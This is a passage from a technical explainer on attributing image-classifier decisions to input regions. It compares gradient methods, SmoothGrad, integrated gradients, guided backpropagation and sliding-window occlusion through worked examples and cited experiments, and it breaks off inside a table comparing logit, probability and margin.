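# Attributing an image classifier's decision to input regions: gradients, occlusion, masking and the receptive-field approach

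## What it means to say that a region caused the decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "wolf". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, so nobody has written down the rules for getting from a picture to its label. Attribution tries to identify which parts of a particular picture led the network to a particular label. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, which often give different results for the same picture, partly because they measure different things.

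### From pixels to a label

A convolutional network receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and processes them in a sequence of layers. The first layer slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is a feature map, a grid with one number per filter at each position. Each filter's numbers form one channel of the map. The next layer applies its own filters to this map, and so on.

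Some layers also shrink the grid. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has reduced each side by a factor of 32 at its last convolutional stage, so a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a 7 by 7 grid. Each position in that grid has a receptive field, the set of input pixels that the architecture allows to influence it. Many of those pixels have almost no influence in practice, and the smaller set that has a meaningful influence is called the effective receptive field.

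The layers after a chosen feature map are its head. A simple head averages each channel over the grid, then computes a weighted sum of those averages for each class. This sum is the class's logit, or raw score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret such a score as the amount of evidence for or against the class in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A last step, softmax, exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. One run from image to output is a forward pass. A backward pass starts at one output and computes gradients back through the layers to the image.

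A region's effect on the decision can depend on whether one explains the logit or the probability. Suppose "husky" has a logit of 2 and "wolf", the only other class, has a logit of 0. The probability of "husky" is then 0.88. If covering a region lowers the wolf logit to −2 and leaves the husky logit unchanged, the probability of "husky" rises to 0.98, although the evidence for a husky has not changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, takes the logit as the score to explain.

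### Attribution maps and their use

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of one image a score for how much it mattered to one output. Software usually draws the map as a heatmap over the image. Red commonly marks features that raise the output, and blue marks those that suppress it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*).

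An attribution explains one output, so the region it identifies can depend on which output is chosen. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate drizzle. Its method searches for the smallest set of pixels that suffices for a class. With the same image and settings, it selected the white scoop at the bottom of the glass when the target was "ice cream" and the brown drizzle on top when the target was "chocolate sauce".

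Some methods score feature-map positions first and derive the pixel scores from them. They usually use the last convolutional layer, which people expect to offer the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail, as *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) notes. That layer's grid is coarse. In a sign-language classifier from *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of a 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which is too large to separate one finger from the next. Upsampling stretches the grid to image size by interpolation, which makes the map smoother but adds no detail.

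People use these maps mainly to catch a classifier that gets the right answer from the wrong part of the picture. The standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the LIME method. The researchers deliberately trained a bad husky-or-wolf classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's maps, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow.

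I would not lean on the maps themselves too heavily here.

LIME hides parts of the photograph and records how the output changes, but the fill value, which replaces each hidden part, can itself carry information. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that replacing each patch of snow with its own average colour produces an off-white mosaic that still resembles snow. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 photographs is better evidence that snow drove the answers, because it does not depend on any map.

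Such flaws can also arise by accident. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner, and networks that appeared to detect cancer but relied on a particular laboratory's staining habits. In *Seeing Why* (2026), a study of quantum and optical classifiers, the maps of leopard pictures put a median 89% of the net evidence in a two-pixel border that covers 23% of the area. The leopard pictures had a dark top row, with a mean brightness of 50 against 150 for the other classes, and trimming 4% from every side removed it. This case is stronger than the snow example because measuring brightness directly confirmed what the maps had suggested. The researchers disclose that they first noticed the border in test pictures and then found the same pattern in the training pictures.

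### Sensitivity, removal and sufficiency

"This region caused the decision" can mean that the output is sensitive to the region, that the output falls when the region is removed, or that the region is enough by itself to produce the decision.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes for a very small change in a pixel. Ancona and colleagues illustrate its limits with an investment example. Capital after ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher as the place to put the next dollar, but the first ranks higher by contribution because it accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

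The removal effect is how much the output falls when a fill value replaces a region. The term ablation also covers the same operation on part of an internal layer. The keep-only score is the output that remains when everything except one region or feature-map position is removed. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) uses a photograph of seals to show how much the results of keeping and removing regions can differ. The smallest region that was enough for the classifier to remain over 90% confident was tiny, with parts of one seal's face and its whiskers. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the answer was much larger, because it had to include the evidence for every seal.

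*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines exactly when a set of pixels S is sufficient or necessary for a model's output. Pixels are removed by drawing their values from a reference distribution, and the output is averaged over the draws. S is sufficient if removing all the other pixels leaves the average within a tolerance ε of the original output. S is necessary if removing S and keeping the rest brings the average within ε of the output for an image with everything removed. This is a strict definition of necessity, since a region whose removal only halves the score does not qualify.

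Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. *GCE-MIL* (2026), on classifiers for microscope slides of tissue, explains that one of several redundant regions can be sufficient without being necessary, while a region that works only in combination with its surroundings can be necessary without being sufficient. Still, every necessary set must share at least one pixel with a given sufficient set if adding pixels to the sufficient set never makes it insufficient and the original output differs from the everything-removed output by more than 2ε. If they shared none, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the output would have to be within ε of both the original and everything-removed outputs.

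### One function, several correct answers

A function of two inputs is enough to show the difficulty. Let f(a, b) = min(1, a + b), where a and b are the evidence in two regions, each 1 when the evidence is present and 0 when it is removed. For example, the regions might contain two seals, either of which is enough for the label. The image has a = b = 1, and the baseline, the input with everything removed, has a = b = 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network with this behaviour in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to illustrate saturation, the state in which more evidence no longer raises the output.

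At a = b = 1 the sum is 2, above the ceiling of 1, so a tiny change in either input doesn't change the output and both gradients are 0. Removing a leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and the same holds for b. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Keeping only one of them gives the full output of 1.

Two other methods divide the credit between the inputs. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output when added. If a is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and b then adds nothing. If b is added first, it gets the full increase instead, so each input averages 0.5. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the image and averages the gradient along the way. At a fraction t of the distance, both inputs equal t and the output is min(1, 2t). The gradient for each input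 is 1 until t reaches one half and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's total change, which is 1 here, gives each input a credit of 0.5.

A useful comparison is the product a × b, which Sarpong and Commey use, again at a = b = 1. In this function, the evidence counts only if both parts are present.

| Measurement | min(1, a + b) | a × b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient for each input | 0 | 1 |
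| Loss when one input is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Loss when both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| Output when only one input is kept | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every number in the table is correct, even though someone who removes one region at a time from the first function will report that neither matters, and someone who keeps one region at a time will report that each is enough. The Shapley value and integrated gradients avoid the misleading zeros, but they give the same scores whether either region is enough or both are required. They also depend on the baseline. If integrated gradients starts from (1, 0), the scores for the product become 0 and 1, and those for min(1, a + b) both become 0.

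Ancona and colleagues found the same thing in a trained network that read a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, but occlusion of single pixels did not. When the researchers blanked pixels in order of score, following the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect. Their explanation is that each pixel in the middle has little effect alone, but many of them together have a large one. Attribution methods commonly disagree in some way. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

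### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Methods can also be wrong, and looking at the map is a poor way to find out. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a map to identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. This requirement is incomplete until the kind of influence is specified. For example, neither input of the min function has any influence when the inputs are removed one at a time.

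Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge maps by eye will favour the method that matches their expectations. For example, the Bangla sign-language study compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two methods that use gradients to weight the channels of a late feature map, on 200 test images. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly over the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. When the researchers kept only the region that Grad-CAM++ had highlighted, confidence fell by 97.4% on average. Keep-only tests favour broad maps, so this result alone is weak evidence against Grad-CAM++, but Grad-CAM also did better on every other measure in the study.

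Overlap with a human annotation has the same weakness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans in which the tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A map that lies entirely on the tumour would look right to a radiologist but might misdescribe the classifier, which could be using those other parts.

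Attribution maps can fail to show whether a network relies on a shortcut, which is the use that made them popular. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first group's training data, on half of each in the second's, and on none in the third's. The first group learned the shortcut, and its score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped being informative. But five attribution methods produced maps that resembled the output of an edge detector and highlighted the watermark in all three groups, even in networks trained without it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in its importance score, while its link to the class during training explained at most 3%.

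All five methods pass signals backwards through the network, and the researchers discarded the sign of the scores, so the result may not apply to occlusion or masking. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. Its maps, pooled over many images, ranked a watermark near the top of 12 image segments at a stage when accuracy had shifted by only 3.6%. Still, a bright watermark on a heatmap is only a reason to run a test, such as deleting the watermark and classifying the image again.

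### Four procedures

Gradient methods run the network forward once and backward once to compute how sensitive a chosen logit is to each pixel. Variants such as integrated gradients average these sensitivities over a series of altered images.

Occlusion covers one patch at a time with a fill value, runs the network again and records the removal effect. Each patch therefore requires a forward pass, and the result depends on the patch size and the fill value.

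Many-region masking hides several regions at once, in many combinations, and uses all the outputs together to score each region. Examples include LIME, the Shapley value, and searches for the smallest mask that preserves or destroys a classification.

The receptive-field approach scores positions in a feature map, for example by blanking all but one position and running the head. It then uses the architecture to translate each position into a region of the image. The name describes several methods rather than one standard algorithm. A closely related method, which Dabkowski and Gal attribute to Cao and colleagues, keeps only a fraction of the network's activations and takes the salient regions from the grid positions that remain.

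## Measuring sensitivity with gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) set out the basic gradient map, which most later gradient methods modify. The method runs an image x through the network, takes the logit S of a chosen class, and runs the backward pass from S to the pixels. This gives a derivative, ∂S/∂x_i, for each colour value of each pixel. A pixel's score is the largest absolute value among its three derivatives. The backward pass can also stop at a feature map, as it does in Grad-CAM.

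In a linear model, S = Σ w_i x_i + b, the size of the weight w_i shows how strongly input i affects the score. Very close to a given image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient's components as the weights: S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + Σ d_i ∂S/∂x_i for a small change d. The pixels with the largest gradient magnitudes are therefore the ones that need the least change to change the logit S by a given amount.

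Taking the gradient of the softmax probability P instead of the logit gives a different map. With two classes, the gradient of P₁ is P₁(1 − P₁) times the difference between the two logits' gradients, so a pixel can score highly only because it affects the rival class. The whole map also fades as the classifier becomes confident, because the factor P₁(1 − P₁) falls from 0.11 at a probability of 0.88 to 0.02 at 0.98. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit when they generated synthetic images of a class, to prevent rival classes from influencing the result.

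They also tested whether the maps showed where the object was. They treated pixels above the 95th percentile as part of the object, extended that area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour and drew a box around it. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this gave an error of 46.4%. The winning method had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on object locations and theirs was not. The gradients clearly carried some information about the object's location, although the colour step also contributed to the result.

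The way gradients are displayed can change the map a good deal. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, probably because the sign depends on context. The gradient for a ball is negative if the ball is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is informative and worth keeping. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map can come out almost entirely black unless the values are capped. Capping them at the 99th percentile was enough to prevent this.

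### Why a gradient does not predict removal

The gradient gives a linear approximation that holds only for small changes, and deleting a region is a large change. A region can therefore have zero gradient and still be essential to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but setting x to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

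The gradient can also be large for reasons unrelated to the effect of removing an input. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its gradient, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), varies between −9 and 11. The gradient at one point, even when computed correctly, therefore gives almost no information about what x contributes.

Real networks show the same behaviour. Smilkov and colleagues added noise to an image, too faint for a person to see, and moved gradually from the original image to the noisy one. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Samek and colleagues describe a similar test with consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output itself. ReLU networks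 are made of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet. In the worst case, the number of jumps grows exponentially with the network's depth.

This explains why plain gradient maps look like scattered dots, but it doesn't prove that the dots are meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues allow that a network might really depend on pixels scattered across the image.

### SmoothGrad

Their remedy was to average the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

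SmoothGrad_i(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∂S/∂x_i evaluated at x + ε_k,

where each ε_k is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, although the best level varies from image to image. They saw little improvement beyond n = 50 copies.

In the sine example, the noise makes the cosine term positive in some copies and negative in others, so the average approaches 1, the slope of the underlying trend. Averaging n independent samples shrinks the random part by a factor of √n. With 50 samples, the cosine term falls from a typical size of about 7 to about 1. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this cancellation, and the result stays near 6.4 regardless of the number of samples.

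SmoothGrad helps much less with saturation. It still measures sensitivity, but over a wider neighbourhood. In Sundararajan and colleagues' function at x = 2, with noise equal to 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only 0.6% of the samples fall on the sloping part, so the averaged gradient is 0.006.

The noisy copies can also contain impossible pixel values. For example, half of the noise draws push a fully white pixel above the maximum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and measured their proportion at up to 12.6%. Smilkov and colleagues originally based their case for SmoothGrad on visual inspection of 200 images. They judged its maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background.

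### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Multiplying a pixel's gradient by its value, x_i × ∂S/∂x_i, gives an estimate of what the pixel contributed to the score. In a linear model, this product is exactly the input's share of the score. It also makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the image creates an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. The product is also 0 for any value encoded as 0, so if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The affected colour depends on the preprocessing. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average from their network's input images, so 0 stood for the average colour.

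Gradient times input still uses the gradient at a single point, so saturation defeats it as well. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, instead averages the gradient along the line from the baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂S/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1.

For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average gradient is 0.5, as it was for min(1, a + b). Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output.

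Software approximates the exact average using m equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value. In the same example, 20 steps give 0.90 and 300 steps give 0.99, if the points start one step from the baseline and the software sets ReLU's gradient at zero to 0, as is usual. One can check the approximation on any image because the exact scores must add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. If the approximate scores don't add up to nearly that value, a larger m is needed.

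Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the logit at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Then g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂S/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at that point. Integrating g′ from α = 0 to α = 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is S(x) − S(x′). Integrating each term of the sum separately gives the integrated-gradients scores, so the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′). The kinks in a ReLU network don't affect this, since its output is continuous.

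A correct total doesn't guarantee a sensible division of the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0, even though setting either input to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Both divisions add up to the correct total, and the researchers call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

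They argue for the straight line on the grounds that it is the only single path from baseline to image that always gives interchangeable inputs equal attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement theorems, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method within a class that meets a different set of requirements. The theorems don't establish that these requirements suit a particular question about an image, such as what would happen if a region were missing.

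### Choosing a baseline

The factor x_i − x′_i is 0 wherever the image matches the baseline, so a black baseline gives black objects zero attribution. Suppose a classifier detects a dark ball by contrast, with S = background brightness − ball brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For a black ball (0) on a white background (1), S = 1.

| Baseline | S at the baseline | Score of the background | Score of the ball |
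| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three rows satisfy completeness, and all three baselines give a logit close to 0, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They add that the baseline should contain no signal. An image of noise also meets that condition, but they thought black might give cleaner pictures of edges. When the object of interest may be dark, it is sensible to compute the map from at least two baselines and to distrust any region whose importance depends on the baseline.

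The baseline also affects what a negative score means. With a black baseline, it means only that brightening those pixels lowered the output on balance along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues used this baseline when they applied the method to a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs. The edges of lesions got positive scores and the interiors negative ones, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But a network that treated a dark interior as evidence of disease would produce the same pattern.

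### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats ReLU units. Ordinarily, a ReLU unit passes the signal back if the unit was active in the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. An older method, the deconvolutional network, ignores forward activity and blocks negative signals. Guided backpropagation passes back only positive signals through active units. The aim is to show the features that activated the network and leave out anything that counted against the class.

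Guided backpropagation does not compute the gradient of the logit. Consider two units that both compute ReLU(x) and a logit S = 3h₁ − 3h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are their outputs. S is always 0, so x has no influence on it. For a positive x, the ordinary gradient is 3 − 3 = 0, but guided backpropagation discards the −3 and gives 3.

Smilkov and colleagues found its maps the sharpest of those they compared, but it often failed on images with uniform backgrounds and was the weakest at telling two objects apart. To test how well each method separated objects, they took pictures containing two recognisable classes, made a map for each class, scaled both maps to the same range and subtracted one from the other. If the maps depend on the class, the two objects should stand out with opposite signs in the result.

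*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) offers an explanation for both findings. It concludes from a theoretical analysis, supported by experiments, that guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network partially reconstruct the input image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision. On this account, the map shows the fine detail of an animal's fur because that detail is in the photograph. Tests that randomise the network's weights can expose the same fault. A user who wants to locate the evidence for a decision has little reason to choose guided backpropagation over SmoothGrad.

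### When the methods agree

Ancona and colleagues worked out when several of these methods give identical scores. They compared gradient times input and integrated gradients with two methods that pass a score backwards through the layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a baseline.

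LRP and DeepLIFT both multiply the input (or its difference from a baseline) by a gradient computed with a substitute for the slope of each nonlinearity. One version of LRP uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input, f(z)/z. For a ReLU, that ratio is the same as the slope: 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. This version of LRP therefore equals gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. It also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline in any network that has no biases (constants added inside the layers) and whose nonlinearities all output 0 for an input of 0.

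In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input. Fading the image towards zero scales the input to every unit by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off and the gradient stays constant along the way. The function in Sundararajan and colleagues' example saturates because of its constants, which act as biases. Networks in use generally have biases, so the equality mainly helps explain why the maps often look alike.

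The effect of removing a single input x_i by setting it to 0 also equals x_i times an average gradient, taken as x_i alone fades to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as the whole image fades, while gradient times input uses the gradient at the original image, without averaging. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so all these methods give the same result if they use zero as the baseline.

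Ancona and colleagues proved that pixel scores can add up to the effect of removing the pixels, for every group of pixels, only if the model is linear. In a nonlinear model, one score per pixel can't represent the interactions between pixels. They measured how far each method falls short by drawing 100 random groups of features of a given size from each input, setting each group to zero and correlating the drop in output with the group's total score. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs. Scores from removing one feature at a time best predicted the effect of removing small groups, but their predictions got steadily worse as the groups grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better on larger groups. For a shallow text classifier, all methods gave nearly the same high correlation because the network was almost linear. On Inception v3, a deep image classifier, the gradient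 methods were poor even at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

### How gradient methods rate now

The original papers judged maps largely by eye or by mathematical properties. Later comparisons often use pixel flipping, which deletes pixels in order of their score in the map, highest first, and records how fast the classifier's output falls. When Samek and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, integrated gradients caused by far the fastest initial fall, ahead of occlusion and LRP, but the fall then stalled. In one example, the classifier's output for a photograph of a dog had lost most of its value after 10% of the flipping, though the photograph still looked almost intact. Integrated gradients had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern that made the picture a dog. A good early result in pixel flipping can therefore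 reflect how easily small changes disrupt the network.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares gradient methods with newer ones on 565 ImageNet photographs. Its main test uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and combines information across all of them. In the table, KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by masking groups of pixels, and AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers.

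| Method | Share of attribution inside the object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Largest change of map under slight noise (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 7.93 | 1.090 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

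The plain gradient came last on all three measures, and integrated gradients improved on it only slightly. SmoothGrad did much better and beat KernelSHAP at pixel flipping, which suggests that noise was a bigger problem than saturation in this network. The first column measures agreement with human outlines, which is weak evidence of faithfulness, but the LRP methods also led at pixel flipping.

The ranking was similar on VGG-16, with smaller differences. SmoothGrad placed 0.533 of its attribution inside the object, compared with 0.522 for the plain gradient and 0.613 for the best LRP variant. Its pixel-flipping result was 9.24, compared with 10.96 for the plain gradient.

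More careful tuning might have improved these results. The researchers tried four step counts for integrated gradients but only a black baseline. SmoothGrad on the transformer worked best at 20% noise, the highest of the three levels they tried, so more noise might have helped further.

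## Occluding one region at a time

Occlusion measures the effect of removing one region of an image at a time, whereas gradient methods measure the effect of very small changes to the image. Occlusion requires only the classifier's scores, not its weights. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to test whether a network recognises an object itself or relies on the object's surroundings.

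### The sliding-window procedure

1. Run the image x through the network and record the output s(x) for the chosen class.
2. Place a square window in the top left corner and replace the pixels inside it with a fill value, such as grey.
3. Run the network on the covered image and subtract the new output from s(x).
4. Move the window by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
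5. Combine the drops into a map.

In symbols, let m_p be a mask that equals 1 inside the window at position p and 0 everywhere else, and let f be an image made of the fill. The covered image is x_p = x(1 − m_p) + f m_p, computed pixel by pixel, and the window's score is

d(p) = s(x) − s(x_p).

A positive score means that covering the window lowered the output, and a negative score means that covering it raised the output. If the stride is smaller than the window, most pixels lie under several windows. A pixel's score can then be the average over all of them:

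A_i = (1/n_i) Σ d(p), summed over the n_i positions p whose window covers pixel i.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) assign each drop to the centre of its window instead. They move a 29-pixel window across a 224 by 224 image with a stride of 3 and upsample the resulting 66 by 66 grid of scores to the size of the image.

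Both versions blur the result. Suppose only one pixel matters, and covering it lowers the output by 1. If the stride is 1, every window containing that pixel scores 1, so the centre-based map shows a solid square as wide as the window. The averaged map has a peak with sloping sides. Away from the edges of the image, a pixel k places to the side of the important one scores (w − k)/w, where w is the window's width, because that is the share of its windows that also cover the important pixel. With a 29-pixel window, a pixel 10 places to the side scores 19/29, or 0.66, although it has no effect on the output.

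### What the grey square showed

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test images. They mapped the probability of the correct class and the most probable label for each position of the square. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the label changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the label depended most on the wheel, and in a picture of an Afghan hound among people, it depended on the dog.

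They also recorded the activity of the feature-map channel that responded most strongly to each uncovered image. In the car picture, this channel responded to text on the bodywork, even though covering the wheel had the largest effect on the classification. The strongest activity inside a network is therefore a poor guide to what its decision depends on.

The researchers concluded that the network was locating the objects. Three pictures can't establish this in general, but the change to "tennis ball" is good evidence for one of them, because the new label matched something still in the picture. The Afghan hound picture is less reassuring, because the network confused it with "ice lolly". *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) points out this confusion and recommends investigating it further.

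Occlusion can also test internal layers. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and checked whether the layer 5 features changed in the same direction each time. Their measure of disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. The network had learned something about which parts correspond across images, without labels for eyes or noses.

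### Window size and stride

Ancona and colleagues show maps made by covering parts of one photograph with grey squares of several sizes. The maps focus on the main subject only when the squares are large. With smaller squares, a reader could conclude that the classifier was using scattered details elsewhere in the picture. Each map correctly shows the effect of removing pieces of a particular size.

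In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested the relation between window size and object size more directly. They placed a tennis ball on a blank background, once at 19 by 19 pixels and once at 84 by 84, and tried windows from 5 to 53 pixels wide. For the large ball, the 5-, 17- and 29-pixel windows all produced blank maps. For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the window until it was much larger than the ball. This is the blurring described above, which occurs because a 53-pixel window overlaps a 19-pixel ball at positions spanning 71 pixels.

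Saturation can explain the blank maps. Suppose four patches of the ball each supply 0.5 units of evidence and the output is capped at 1. Covering one patch leaves 1.5 units and covering two leaves 1, so the output stays at 1 in both cases. It falls only when a window covers at least three patches. A small window is therefore best for finding a small, indispensable detail, and a large one is best for finding an object that is recognisable from any of several parts.

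The right window size depends on the object, which the user may not know in advance. On 1,735 ImageNet photographs, Bansal and colleagues found that varying the window size from 5 to 53 pixels changed occlusion maps more than varying the number of noisy copies changed SmoothGrad maps. Changing the size from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps looking almost identical, but the error in locating the object varied by about 10% of its average. It is sensible to compute maps at two or three sizes and report the size with every map.

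A small stride samples more positions and avoids missing an object that straddles two windows, but halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs, and a small stride can't remove the blur from a large window. A stride equal to the window's width covers each pixel once, which needs few runs and is easy to interpret, but an object split between two windows may score zero in both if either half is enough for the label. A stride of a quarter to a half of the window's width is a reasonable compromise for a first map. A stride larger than the window leaves some pixels untested.

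### What to put in the hole

The method does not specify how to hide a region. The usual options are to replace it with black, grey, random noise, a blurred copy of the original or content from a generative model. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) lists this arbitrariness among the method's main disadvantages.

Grey, often the average colour of the training images, creates weaker edges than black in most photographs, but it hides little if the object is grey. Black has the same weakness with dark objects. Random pixel values avoid a uniform patch but add strong texture. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports that Zhou and colleagues used them in place of grey. Blur blends into its surroundings better than any of these fills, but it leaves some of the evidence in place.

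Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence remains in a photograph after the bird in it is replaced. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced everything inside the outline and ran the Inception-v3 classifier on the result.

| Fill inside the bird's outline | Share still classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
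| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur does a poor job of removing a bird. When the researchers blurred every photograph in a separate set of 2,000 in full, the average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32. Grey leaves the bird's silhouette, which may explain part of its 13.3%. But the figures don't prove that noise is the best fill. A classifier can legitimately recognise some birds from their habitat, and noise may lower accuracy by disrupting its use of the background.

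### Logit, probability or margin

Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class. Other options are the class's logit and the margin, which is that logit minus the largest logit of any other class. The table shows how the three differ for a classifier with two classes, "husky" and "wolf".

| Effect of covering the window | Logits before (husky, wolf) | Logits after | Drop in husky logit | Drop in husky probability | Drop in margin |
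| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes husky evidence | 4, 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 0.61 | 3 |
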